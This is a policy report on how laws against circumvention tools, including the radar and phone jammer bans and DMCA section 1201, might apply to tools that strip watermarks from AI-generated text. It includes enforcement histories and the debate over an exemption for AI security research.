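*Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994) concerned a federal criminal law covering products "primarily intended or designed for use" with drugs. The Supreme Court decided that "primarily intended" referred to a product's likely use, so sellers could not avoid liability by denying that they wanted anyone to take drugs. Prosecutors also had to prove that the seller knew customers in general were likely to use the product with drugs, but not that the seller knew any particular customer's plans.

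The law in *Posters* was easier to defend because it listed typical items and the evidence a court should consider, such as instructions, advertising and paraphernalia's share of sales. The Court upheld the convictions but left open how the law would apply to an ordinary merchant who sold only things like scales, mirrors and razor blades. A general paraphraser raises much the same question.

### When makers answer for their users

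Even without a tool ban, courts sometimes hold a company responsible for what its customers do. The main American cases are about copyright. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for infringement by owners of its Betamax video recorder, because the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court added that a company is liable if it distributes a product to promote infringement, even if the product also has lawful uses. Grokster had tried to attract former users of Napster, a music-sharing service shut down over piracy.

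In March 2026 the Court restricted this liability further in *Cox v. Sony*. A jury had awarded record companies a billion dollars against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were pirating music. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) explains that the justices unanimously found such knowledge insufficient and required that the provider intend the infringement. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* says the two ways to prove intent are to show that the company induced the infringement or that it sold a service "tailored to infringement".

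Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) says the ruling in Cox v. Sony overturned decades of lower-court decisions that had treated knowledge of infringement as enough for contributory liability. *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a notice from the intellectual property lawyers' association AIPLA, says Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but wanted to keep other routes to liability.

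Because of *Cox*, judges are unlikely to add a "should know" test themselves in copyright cases, but Congress can still write one into a statute, as it did in the Clean Air Act. Copyright law would often be no help against a watermark remover anyway, because a student who strips the mark from an AI-written essay usually infringes nobody's copyright. A ban on the tools would not depend on copyright infringement.

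### When publishing code is speech

Some evasion tools are only published code, which US courts treat as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

That protection has limits. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the appeal in the DeCSS case, another court agreed that code is speech but noted that code also performs a function when a computer runs it. The government may regulate that function if the rule serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. The court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting DeCSS or linking to it.

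A paper explaining a watermark's weakness would have more legal protection than a program that anyone can download and run. A paid service has the weakest claim to it, because its customers get only the edited file, not the code.

*Hoffman Estates* confirmed that the government may ban advertisements for illegal activity, but truthful advertising for a lawful service has had some constitutional protection since 1976. The case that the Department of Justice cites to support banning advertisements for *lawful* secret recording dates from 1974, before that protection began, so it may be a weak precedent. An American ban on advertising watermark removal would therefore be much easier to defend if removal were itself illegal.

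### Four tools under every test

If a legislature rewrote each test to cover removing machine-readable AI marks, and also made it an offence to remove such a mark in order to deceive, the results for four tools would differ widely.

A text editor drops metadata when someone pastes a formatted document into it. Edwards strips metadata from every Word document before posting it online. A test based only on a tool's effect would ban the editor, but nearly every other test would allow it.

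A general paraphraser rewords any text, and a complete rewrite also removes a text watermark. The purpose tests would not cover it as long as most customers wanted clearer prose. The Clean Air Act test is more likely to cover it. A prosecutor could argue that losing the watermark is "a principal effect" because it happens with every full rewrite, and that the seller should know some customers want the watermark gone. The seller would reply that the loss is only a by-product.

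A law can most easily target a service advertised as a watermark remover, though section 3A's test would depend on the service's expected customers. A seller who promises to fool teachers faces more legal risk than one whose customers are novelists cleaning up their own drafts.

The hardest case is attack code published with a research paper. Its author wants to measure a watermark's robustness, but the code removes marks and has little other practical use. The two treaties wouldn't cover the author, who doesn't intend any deception. Section 3A might, since someone who publishes code for anyone to download may well believe that misuse is likely.

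| Test | Text editor | General paraphraser | Advertised remover | Research attack code | If the remover changes only its advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical effect (US jammer law) | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Still caught |
| Designed, mainly used or marketed for removal (section 1201) | Spared | Spared unless marketed for removal | Caught | Probably caught unless a research exemption applies | Escapes the marketing test only |
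| Primarily useful for removal, with reason to know (section 2512) | Spared | Spared, but advertising it for removal is illegal | Caught if specialised; the advertisement is illegal either way | Probably caught, along with people who download it | Escapes the advertising ban only |
| A principal effect, and should know (Clean Air Act) | Probably spared | Arguable | Caught | Probably caught | Probably still caught |
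| Intends criminal use or believes it likely (section 3A) | Spared | Usually spared | Depends on expected customers | Uncertain | Removes evidence, but not the offence |
| Designed for crime and intended for it (Budapest and UN conventions) | Spared | Spared | Caught if the seller intends deception | Spared | May escape for lack of proof |
| Suspicious circumstances (section 149) | Usually spared | Usually spared | Depends on the circumstances | Usually spared | Makes the seller look less suspicious; little change for holders |
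| Liability for users' acts (*Cox*) | Spared | Spared | Caught if it encourages deception that then occurs | Probably spared | Escapes unless the service is tailored to deception |

Changing the advertising helps the seller of a watermark "remover" most if the tool was only ever a paraphraser. The seller could stop promising to remove watermarks, offer "natural prose" instead and keep running the same model. Under the tests in sections 1201 and 2512, the service would then be as legal as any other paraphraser, because it is designed the same way. Prosecutors could look for the kinds of evidence listed in *Posters*, such as instructions to customers or where most of the sales come from, but they would have to investigate each company separately. Rebranding helps much less if the program was built to find and disrupt one developer's watermark, because that purpose is evident from its code.

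## Did bans on radar and signal jammers work?

A radar detector warns a driver that police are measuring speeds nearby, while a radar jammer is meant to stop police from getting a reading. US federal law bans jammers but leaves detectors to the states, most of which allow them in private cars.

Police radar sends out a radio signal and picks up its reflection from a car. The car's motion shifts the frequency of the reflection, and the radar gun calculates the car's speed from that shift. A radar detector only picks up the outgoing signal, whereas a jammer sends a signal back. The Fifth Circuit's *Radar Solutions, Ltd. v. The United States Federal Communications Commission* (2010) describes a common kind of jammer, which mixes an artificial signal into the reflection so that the gun has several signals to interpret.

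Federal law treats radar jammers and radar detectors differently because Congress told the FCC to prevent harmful radio interference, not to help police catch speeders. Jamming police radar disrupts an authorised service, whereas a detector doesn't affect the signal. The FCC explained this distinction in a 1996 public notice, "FCC Regulates Radar Transmitters, But Not Radar Detectors", which described intentional jamming as "malicious interference" and warned that people who used jammers risked fines or prosecution.

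Drivers who wanted to avoid speeding tickets could therefore still buy a legal product in most of the country. That probably reduced demand for jammers, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

### Rocky Mountain Radar

Rocky Mountain Radar sold a jammer called the Spirit II, which it advertised as making a car "electronically invisible" to police radar. In February 1997 the FCC issued a citation, a formal warning that carries no fine, telling the company to stop making and marketing the device. The company stopped selling it but challenged the decision. In July the FCC also warned Damark, one of the company's distributors.

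The company mainly argued that FCC rules covered devices that "generate" radio energy, while the Spirit II only reflected energy from the police radar. It submitted laboratory reports to prove this. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (1997) pointed out that one laboratory had tested the jammer without a radar signal, although the device was built to work only when it received one. When it did, the Spirit II altered the incoming energy and sent out a new signal, which the FCC considered generating radio energy.

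The company also argued that its jammer qualified for an exemption for electronics in vehicles, and that each state should decide whether to ban it. The FCC rejected both arguments.

In 1998 a federal appeals court sided with the FCC in *Rocky Mountain Radar, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*. Judge McKay wrote that "generate" could ordinarily mean "produce" or "propagate", and that a broad reading suited a law meant to limit interference. The court also gave the FCC substantial deference in interpreting its own rules. The seller of a watermark remover could easily make an argument like Rocky Mountain Radar's, for example that the program only rewords a text and doesn't "remove" anything. The drafters of a new ban would be unwise to rely on deference to defeat such an argument, because the Supreme Court narrowed that kind of deference in 2019.

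In 2005 the FCC learned that the company had two new products, the RMR-C450, which combined a detector with a jammer, and the RMR-S201, which was only a jammer. TV Technology's *FCC Issues Fine Over Police Radar Jammer* reports that the company obtained FCC certification by presenting them as radar detectors, then also advertised them as "scramblers". Because the law distinguished detectors from jammers, the company could bring jammers to market by passing them off as detectors.

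The FCC proposed a $25,000 fine in 2007. The base amount was $14,000, and the FCC added $11,000 because the company had known since the earlier case that such devices were illegal. It also warned several retailers that they could be fined up to $11,000 per violation, or per day, if they kept selling the jammers.

Rocky Mountain Radar didn't respond to the notice. After the FCC ordered it to pay, the company sued the FCC, a move the appeals judges later called odd, and the FCC countersued for the money. The trial court ruled for the FCC, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the decision in February 2010.

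On appeal, the company argued that its product hadn't worked. In one FCC test, officials aimed a police radar gun at a moving car fitted with a jammer, and the company said the gun had read the speed correctly. The judges found that this made no difference, because the company's owner had admitted that the devices took in a radar signal, mixed in another and sent the result back. An unlicensed device that did that was illegal whether or not it fooled the police.

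Under the technical-effect test, the government didn't have to prove that anyone had escaped a ticket. The FCC still needed about 14 years from its public notice to win a final judgment for $25,000, even though the company had a known address and advertised openly. The first citation got the Spirit II off the market, but the company stayed in the jammer business.

### Sellers of phone, GPS and Wi-Fi jammers

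Jammers that block phones, satellite navigation and Wi-Fi are more dangerous than radar jammers, partly because, as the FCC warns, they can disrupt police, fire and ambulance radio.

In 2011 the FCC ordered 20 online retailers in 12 states to stop marketing jammers. Urgent Communications' *FCC takes widespread enforcement action against jamming-equipment retailers* reports that the agency threatened penalties of $16,000 to $112,500 for each device or each day of marketing. The FCC could not fine the retailers immediately, because federal law requires it to warn businesses it doesn't regulate before penalising them. A retailer could therefore sell jammers until its first warning with little financial risk.

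The largest case involved C.T.S. Technology, a Chinese manufacturer that sold jammers through its own websites and other platforms. They ranged from pocket devices that reached a few yards to models that could disrupt communications for several blocks. Some looked like cigarette packs or paintings, according to Next TV's *FCC Proposes Fining Signal Jammer $34.9 Million*. The company falsely claimed on its website that the FCC had approved some of the jammers.

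In 2014 the FCC proposed fining C.T.S. $34,912,500, the maximum penalty of $122,500 for each of 285 models. C.T.S. never answered. The Chinese authorities ignored the FCC's request to deliver the papers, according to Wireless Estimator's *Company offering cell, drone and other jammers is fined $35 million*. The FCC made the fine final in May 2016. No payment appears to have been reported. Marcus Spectrum's *Jammer Enforcement Actions at FCC*, a commentary from a radio-policy consultancy, had predicted that C.T.S. would probably never pay.

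Yet the FCC (2016) said C.T.S. had taken several measures that appeared to bring its marketing into line with US law. An uncollectable fine may therefore have had some effect, perhaps because C.T.S. still wanted to sell other electronics to Americans. It's hard to know, since the company didn't explain the change.

The legal basis for the fine was also weaker than its size suggests. Marcus Spectrum quotes lawyers at CommLawBlog, who pointed out that C.T.S. had shipped only ten devices to the United States, all to FCC staff posing as customers. It had only advertised the other 275 models online, where anyone in the world could see them. The lawyers thought prices in US dollars were some evidence that C.T.S. was targeting Americans, but they doubted that failing to turn American customers away was enough for a violation. A country trying to fine a foreign website for offering a humanizer would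 face much the same difficulty.

C.T.S. was not the only such seller. Marcus Spectrum says it received dozens of emails from another Chinese company advertising jammers, and passed them on to the FCC.

### Online marketplaces

By 2024 much of the trade had moved to large shopping sites. An NBC investigation found nine independent sellers offering jammers on Amazon, according to Fortune (2024). Fung (2024) reported in *FCC investigates Amazon over alleged marketing of wireless signal jammers* that the FCC then confirmed it was investigating "several" retailers, including Amazon, over equipment sold without its authorisation. The FCC had warned the 20 smaller retailers 13 years earlier.

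The FCC's biggest marketplace campaign since then has been Operation Clean Carts. The FCC's *Chairman Carr Announces Initial Success of “Operation Clean Carts”* (2025) describes the campaign as targeting equipment on the Covered List, which contains products that the government considers a national security risk, such as some Huawei watches and Dahua security cameras. Neither this announcement nor the six-month update mentions jammers, so the millions of listings that marketplaces have removed are not evidence that the jammer ban is working.

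The campaign does show what marketplaces can do when a regulator presses them. The FCC's *Chairman Carr Announces Six Months of Operation Clean Carts Success* (2026) reports that marketplaces removed or blocked more than three million listings in six months. They used software to search text and pictures, checked sellers before letting them offer riskier products, and tried to stop banned items from reappearing under new names. Sellers responded by misspelling brands, altering photographs and listing products in unrelated categories. We can't tell how well the screening worked without knowing how many listings survived.

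In July 2026 the FCC adopted rules that could matter more for jammers. Online platforms must follow the agency's equipment rules even when the goods belong to outside sellers (FCC 2026). Responsibility for such goods was also an issue in the emissions case against eBay. Platforms must display the FCC identification number of any certified device, but they don't have to check the numbers that sellers supply. That is a sizeable gap, given that C.T.S. made up FCC approvals and Rocky Mountain Radar got genuine ones under a false description.

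### Catching the people who use them

Although a working jammer can be traced, investigators usually start looking only after someone complains.

A Florida commuter kept a phone jammer behind a seat cover for about two years to stop other drivers from talking on their phones. It went unnoticed until April 2013, when the phone company MetroPCS told the FCC that its towers were losing service during rush hour. Eight days later, agents traced the signal to a blue SUV. Sheriff's deputies soon stopped the car, losing contact with their own dispatcher as they approached. The FCC fined the driver $48,000, according to Wireless Estimator.

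In the best-known case, a driver near Newark airport plugged in a jammer to block the GPS tracker his employer had put in the company pickup truck. The jammer also disrupted a navigation system the airport was testing for aircraft. AVweb's *GPS Jammer Fined $32,000* says such devices cost as little as $68 online, while the airport's system had cost millions.

In August 2013 the FCC proposed fining a driver $31,875 for breaking its rules on jammers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the FCC raised the base amount from $22,000 to $42,500 because of the danger to aircraft, then took off a quarter because the driver had handed over the jammer voluntarily. CommLawBlog (2016) reports that he eventually settled for $2,360 in four instalments, with the remaining $29,515 due only if he broke the jammer rules again within three years. He also lost his job, which was probably a heavier penalty than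 the fine.

Despite that well-publicised case, another driver did the same thing near the same airport. The FCC began investigating him in 2018, and he agreed to pay $5,000, with another $15,000 due if he broke the settlement within ten years, according to Inside Towers' *NJ Resident to Pay FCC $5,000 to Settle GPS Interference Case*. He too was driving a vehicle connected with his employer.

One of these people was annoyed by strangers' phone calls, and at least one of the others disliked being tracked at work. None of them was running a criminal gang. Marcus Spectrum argues that most phone and GPS jamming comes from such annoyances and privacy worries, and that a ban won't remove the demand while they remain. People who use humanizers because they fear a false accusation are in a similar position.

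We can't tell from the known cases how many drivers use jammers without being caught. Roadside monitoring gives a better idea. Between 2016 and 2019, the EU-funded STRIKE3 project ran monitors in more than 20 countries and recorded several hundred thousand incidents of interference with satellite navigation. Much of the interference was probably accidental, from faulty or badly shielded equipment, but the project attributed tens of thousands of the incidents to jammers.

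Those figures count events, not devices, so one delivery driver who passes a monitor twice a day could account for hundreds. They also don't include a comparison with a Europe where jammers were legal. But they show that jammers remained in regular use on roads in countries that restrict their sale.

Removing watermarks from AI-generated text gives investigators even fewer leads than signal jamming does. A phone company notices when its towers lose service and has a financial reason to complain, but no one's equipment fails when a student removes a watermark from an essay.

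### Radar detectors and the devices that find them

Virginia and Washington, DC ban radar detectors, and federal rules ban them in commercial trucks. These bans can be hard to enforce because a detector disturbs nobody, and police usually can't tell from outside whether a passing car has one, especially if the driver hides it before stopping.

Manufacturers began selling police a "radar detector detector" that let an officer identify a car with a detector as it drove by. Most radar detectors produce a weak radio signal inside the case and combine it with incoming radar to make the radar easier to process. A little of that signal leaks out, and the police device picks it up.

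Makers of radar detectors then changed the frequency of the leaked signal or shielded it better, and advertised their products as undetectable. The police bought more sensitive equipment, and the makers improved the shielding again. Each round made detectors more expensive to build but also gave the makers a new feature to sell. The drivers most likely to pay for it were those with the most to lose from being caught.

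AI watermarks could lead to the same kind of escalation. If investigators developed software that recognised the traces watermark removers leave, the makers of those tools would have a reason to reduce the traces. Updating a program is also much quicker than redesigning a device and persuading people to replace it.

It is harder to tell whether the detector bans slowed traffic. Drivers with detectors can slow down for the radar and speed up once past it, so police readings would make them look more careful than they are. Comparing Virginia with a neighbouring state is also unreliable, because the states differ in roads, speed limits and penalties. The bans may help police catch individual speeders even if average speeds hardly change.

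### Pressure to allow some jamming

The federal jammer ban has always been unusually strict. Fortune reports that even local police may not use jammers, although federal officers can in some circumstances. The strongest pressure for an exception has come from state prisons, where inmates use smuggled phones to organise crimes outside. The Georgia Attorney General's office says the state's prisons seized more than 15,500 phones in a single year.

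Federal prisons have long been able to jam phones, but state and local ones could not. The FCC proposed changing this in September 2025, and on 19 November 2026 it voted unanimously to let state prisons jam phones (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Unanimously Approves Prison Jamming Order*).

The Communications Act forbids interference with *authorised* radio communications, and the FCC cannot waive a law that Congress passed. It instead created a category of unauthorised signals that includes those from contraband phones. Under that reasoning, blocking a contraband phone's signal doesn't break that part of the Act. AT&T, Verizon and the wireless industry group CTIA disputed the FCC's power to do this, according to the Office of Rep. David Kustoff's *Sen. Cotton, Rep. Kustoff Pressure FCC's Carr to Allow Mobile Phone Jamming* (2026).

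The practical objection to jamming phones in prisons is that radio signals don't stop at the prison wall. In a government test at a South Carolina prison, researchers found a risk of harmful interference 20 and 40 metres from the jammer. TIA (2026), a telecommunications industry group, points out that they didn't try to find out how much farther the risk extended. Three days before the FCC vote, the wireless trade group CTIA was still asking for stronger protection for networks and emergency calls (Keith, 2026, *Wireless Industry Seeks Changes to FCC’s Proposed Prison Phone Jamming Rules*).

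Prisons had another option, called managed access, in which a local network captures phone signals and lets through only approved devices. A jammer blocks every phone in its range, including those of staff, according to a study submitted by T-Mobile (2018). T-Mobile had an interest in the outcome because jammers could disrupt its service, but it was right that jammers can't exempt approved phones. The FCC chairman nonetheless concluded that the existing measures had helped "but not nearly enough", according to an FCC statement.

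Commissioner Anna Gomez supported the FCC's proposal in 2025 but worried about letting jamming equipment "formally enter the American market", Prison Phone Justice reported. Until now, customs officers and marketplaces could treat almost any jammer offered to a civilian buyer as illegal. With lawful prison sales, they may have to check who is buying. The proposal tried to limit this problem by allowing only FCC-approved equipment, used by prison officials. The order is barely two weeks old, so it is not yet known whether those limits will keep other people from getting jammers.

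The prison dispute is also the clearest evidence that the ban prevented legitimate activity, since officials with a serious reason to block phones spent years asking for permission. But there's little sign that the ban discouraged people from making or using ordinary radio equipment, probably because few ordinary products are designed to block other people's signals.

### What the ban changed

The bans most clearly affected open sales by American businesses. Rocky Mountain Radar withdrew the Spirit II after one citation, before paying any fine, and the threat of daily penalties gave the 20 online retailers good reason to stop. A company with premises, a brand and other products to sell has a lot to lose. The effect on open sales deserves some weight, because a driver who can't find a jammer in an ordinary shop may never look elsewhere.

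The ban did much less to stop imports. A cheap device in a small parcel is easy to miss, and a seller in China can ignore the FCC's letters. Marcus Spectrum suggested more customs inspections and said delivery companies such as FedEx should ask tougher questions. Neither measure would stop anyone from downloading a watermark remover from abroad.

The ban on signal jammers also didn't stop determined users, mainly, it seems, because they were unlikely to be caught, not because the fines were too small. A Florida commuter received a $48,000 penalty, which would frighten most people, but only after he had jammed phones on his way to work for two years.

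## What have bans on breaking digital locks stopped, and whom have they deterred?

Unlike the jammer ban, section 1201 of US copyright law applies mostly to software, so its record is a better guide to what would happen if a country banned watermark removers.

Congress passed section 1201 in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Home computers and the internet had made it easy to share accurate copies of music and films, and publishers wanted to protect their work with technical locks, as Stoel Rives' *The Anti-Circumvention Rules of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* explains. A 1996 copyright treaty also required its members to protect such locks by law.

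### One use ban and two tool bans

The use ban in section 1201 forbids people to break an access control, a lock that keeps them from opening a work without permission, such as the encryption on a DVD. One tool ban covers the means of breaking access controls, and the other covers the means of breaking copy controls, which let people open a work but limit what they can do with it. Section 1201 doesn't forbid the act of breaking a copy control. The copying that follows may be fair use, which needs no permission, and if it isn't, ordinary copyright law already forbids it.

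A copyright owner can claim $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each tool supplied, without proving any loss. People who break the law wilfully and for profit face up to five years in prison for a first offence. According to the text published by the U.S. Copyright Office, Congress delayed the ban on circumvention itself for two years but did not delay the bans on tools, which is why the first important case was about a tool.

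### What happened to DeCSS

Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, released the DVD-decryption program DeCSS in October 1999. Eight film studios sued in New York the following January, and within days a judge ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to take the program off its website. The magazine complied but linked to other sites that offered DeCSS, and by July it listed nearly 500 of them. The final order in the case, *Reimerdes*, banned the links too, and the appeals court upheld that order in *Corley*.

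The defendants had argued that an order was pointless because DeCSS was already everywhere. Judge Lewis Kaplan replied that accepting this argument would reward people for spreading a forbidden tool as fast as possible, and that a ruling would at least warn others. That is reasonable as a legal principle, but the order didn't get DeCSS off the internet. Programmers printed the code on T-shirts, rewrote it as a long haiku and encoded it in a prime number. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice in 2003. In 2004, a California appeals court in a separate trade-secret case decided that the information had probably spread too widely to still count as a secret. Other programmers wrote libdvdcss, a free library that does the same job, and its French host still offers it for download.

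### Companies closed, but programs moved

Section 1201 worked much better against American companies. 321 Studios, a Missouri company, sold popular programs for copying DVDs. In February 2004 a federal judge ordered it to stop. The company then removed the decryption component, which customers could find elsewhere for free, and sold the programs without it, but it faced more lawsuits and closed that August. RealNetworks, a much larger software company, lost a preliminary ruling over its own DVD copier in 2009. The next year it agreed to withdraw the product and pay the studios $4.5 million.

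Sellers abroad lasted longer. SlySoft sold a program called AnyDVD from Antigua. A court there fined SlySoft's owner $30,000 in 2014 after a complaint by the group that licenses Blu-ray encryption. SlySoft closed in 2016, but within weeks its developers were selling AnyDVD again under the name RedFox.

Free software has been the hardest to remove. In 2024 Nintendo sued the developers of Yuzu, a program that let people play Switch games on a computer. The developers settled in about a week, paid $2.4 million and shut the project down. But other programmers had already copied the code, and more than 8,500 copies remained on GitHub alone. Because one intermediary hosted them all, Nintendo could have them removed two months later with a single notice instead of thousands of lawsuits.

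GitHub's handling of youtube-dl shows the risk of relying on intermediaries. The program downloads videos from YouTube and other sites. Its users include journalists and archivists as well as people who want free music. On 23 October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) told GitHub that youtube-dl violated section 1201, citing test code that downloaded parts of several pop songs. GitHub removed the program the same day.

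The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, replied that youtube-dl didn't break any lock, since it ran the same code that YouTube sends to every browser. The developers replaced the disputed tests, and GitHub restored the program on 16 November. GitHub also promised to have specialists review every future claim under section 1201, to resolve unclear cases in the developer's favour, and to put $1 million into a legal defence fund. Because of one letter, and without any court ruling, a widely used program was off GitHub for more than three weeks. It might have stayed down longer if it had been less well known.

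### Did people copy less?

There seems to be no good measurement of how much copying section 1201 prevented. The law applied to the whole country at once, and file sharing, broadband and legal streaming all grew in the same years, so a simple comparison of piracy before and after 1998 would be weak evidence of the law's effect.

Some economists have measured the effect of the locks themselves. Laurina Zhang (2018), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, found that digital sales rose by about 10% when record companies stopped locking their downloads, and by more for less popular albums. William Volckmann (2024), in *The Revenue Effects of Denuvo Digital Rights Management on PC Video Games*, found that games lost about 20% of their revenue on average if someone broke the lock soon after release, and close to none if the lock held for 12 weeks.

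Neither study isolates the effect of the law, but the games result suggests that a ban could be worth having even if it only delays a tool, because a game earns most of its money in its first weeks. The result is less encouraging for AI watermarks, since a working remover can be used on new text until the developer changes the watermark.

### Researchers who held back

The best-known example of the law's chilling effect involves watermarks. In 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a music and technology industry group, invited the public to try to remove inaudible watermarks it was considering for songs. Music players would have checked for the marks before playing or copying a file. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues reported that they had defeated all four watermarks in the challenge. They gave up any claim to the prize so they could publish.

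In April 2001, an industry lawyer warned Felten that publishing his team's paper could lead to legal action under the DMCA, and the team withdrew it from a conference that month. The researchers then sued for a declaration that publishing it was legal. The industry said it had never meant to sue, the researchers presented the paper in August, and a judge dismissed their case in November. The delay lasted only about four months, but ending it took a well-known professor, a lawsuit and the EFF's lawyers.

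Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer who had worked on a program that removed restrictions from Adobe's electronic books, fared worse. The FBI arrested him in Las Vegas in July 2001, after he had spoken at a hacker conference about the weaknesses of e-book security. He spent about three weeks in jail and could not go home until December. The charges concerned the program, which his employer ElcomSoft sold, and not the talk, but many researchers took the case as a warning about both. A jury acquitted ElcomSoft in December 2002. Jurors said afterwards that they thought the product was illegal but didn't believe the company had meant to break the law.

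In August 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had found a serious flaw in an Intel system for protecting video. He would not publish the details because he travelled to the United States and feared legal action there. In 2005 Felten and his student Alex Halderman discovered that copy-protected CDs from Sony BMG left customers' computers open to attack. They spent several weeks consulting lawyers before going public, while people kept playing the discs.

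These cases are well documented, but we can't infer from them how common the problem was, because researchers who quietly chose another subject left no record. Most of the famous cases also date from the law's first few years, before the exemptions for security research became broad. But as recently as 2024, Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, said that companies had often used the DMCA to hit back at researchers (Alger, 2024, *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*).

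### Printer cartridges and garage doors

Some companies used section 1201 against competitors that had nothing to do with piracy. Lexmark put chips in its printer cartridges so that its printers would reject other brands. In 2002 it sued Static Control, which made chips that let refilled cartridges work. Lexmark won a preliminary order in February 2003, which lasted until an appeals court lifted it in October 2004. The court reasoned that anyone who bought the printer could already read the software inside, so the chip didn't control access to it.

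Chamberlain, which made garage-door openers, sued Skylink over a universal remote control and lost in 2004. The appeals court said section 1201 applied only where circumvention had some reasonable connection to copyright infringement, and opening one's own garage had none. Another appeals court rejected that requirement in 2010, so the outcome can depend on which court hears the case.

Both rivals won, but only after expensive litigation, and a smaller company might have given up. An AI company could use a loosely worded ban on evasion tools in much the same way, for example by suing a competitor whose editing software happened to weaken the AI company's watermark.

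### What supporters of the law say

Rightsholders defend section 1201 mainly by arguing that streaming, rental and other services couldn't exist without locks. Copyright Alliance's *Anti-Circumvention of Technological Protection Measures* argues that legal protection encouraged copyright owners to put their work online and offer it in new ways. The group, which represents rightsholders, wants access controls protected "even in the absence of any nexus to infringing conduct", the position Chamberlain lost on. It reasons that a rental service needs its lock to work against every customer, including those who would never share a file.

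The argument is plausible, and film companies probably would have been slower to put their catalogues online if anyone could have sold a copying program in a shop. But it's hard to say how much the law contributed. Record companies had dropped the locks on most of their downloads by 2009, and they kept selling downloads without them.

The Copyright Office largely sided with the rightsholders in its 2017 report on section 1201, which it called the first comprehensive public study of the section (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Office Releases Report on Section 1201*, 2017). Its recommendations were modest and mostly concerned exemptions, not the core of the law, according to Copyright and Technology's *Copyright Office Releases Results of Section 1201 Study* (2017). The Office favoured broader permanent exemptions for security and encryption research, and wanted Congress to let people who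 qualify for an exemption get help from others. It did not propose repealing either tool ban.

### Exemptions that don't cover tools

Every three years, people can ask for temporary exemptions from the use ban. They must show that the ban is stopping them from making lawful use of some class of works, or probably will within three years. The Copyright Office collects evidence and makes a recommendation, and the Librarian of Congress decides. Each exemption lasts three years, and then somebody has to apply again. The Office now has a shorter procedure for renewals, but small groups still have to keep track of the deadlines. In August 2026 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity, was applying again for exemptions that cover modifying the software on TVs and routers and repairing medical devices, according to its *Freedom for Hacking!!1* (2026).

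The main gap is that the Librarian can excuse people only from the ban on circumventing access controls, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Study* explains. The bans on tools stay in force, so a farmer may have permission to get past the lock on a tractor's software to repair it, but nobody may sell the farmer a program to do it. In practice, the exemption is most useful to people who can write their own tools or are willing to download one from somebody breaking the law.

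Security researchers can often write their own circumvention programs. Early exemptions for them covered only narrow subjects, such as copy-protected CDs after the Sony BMG affair. A broader one in 2015 covered consumer devices, cars, voting machines and some medical devices. The Librarian of Congress extended it to other kinds of computers in 2018 (U.S. Copyright Office, 2018) and relaxed its conditions again in 2021. The exemption still doesn't let researchers release circumvention programs to the public.

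The exemption is now up for renewal, and the petitioners include the computer scientists Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin (*Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*). On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office said it planned to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical-device repair, which had drawn serious opposition and needs a full review. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* groups the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December to file their evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. The renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

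### The refused exemption for AI testing

In the previous round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption covering research into whether AI systems are trustworthy. In support, the Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a memorandum from an industry group and academic researchers, asked for an exemption for good-faith research "not limited to security or safety". The existing exemption for security research might not apply to a tester who looks for racial bias in a model, for example, because that may not be security research in the usual sense.

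The Copyright Office refused an exemption for AI security research in October 2024, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). It concluded that section 1201 wasn't what was stopping the researchers. In its full recommendation, the Office attributed the obstacles to AI companies' terms of service and safety rules. An exemption from copyright law couldn't remove those, so a company could still close a researcher's account. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quoted an Office lawyer named Wilson, who said that the decision was no judgement on the value of the research and that the request "simply was not within the scope of 1201".

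HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for finding flaws, had backed the petition. Its *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* called the outcome a partial victory because researchers don't need an exemption to use common testing methods if those methods don't break a digital lock. But the Office's reading doesn't bind courts or protect researchers from claims for breach of contract. Companies' own promises not to sue researchers also tend to leave out flaws unrelated to security, according to Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*.

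The refusal matters for any future ban on AI evasion tools because a legislature could write a generous research exemption into the ban and still leave researchers exposed under their contracts with AI companies.

### Green v. Department of Justice

Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Huang, an inventor, challenged section 1201 in 2016 with the EFF's help. Green wanted to publish a book about security research that included code for getting past locks. Huang wanted to sell a device that could edit and save high-definition video. They argued that section 1201 restricted so much fair use that it violated the First Amendment, and that the exemption process made people ask the government for permission to speak.

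According to Copyright Alliance's *Green (EFF) v. DOJ*, a district court dismissed the broadest claims in June 2019 but let the plaintiffs continue with claims about their own projects. Green got much of what he wanted without a ruling in his favour, because the government conceded that his book would not break the law. In 2022 an appeals court decided that he therefore had no reason to fear prosecution. Huang's device differed from the book because it would itself circumvent digital locks.

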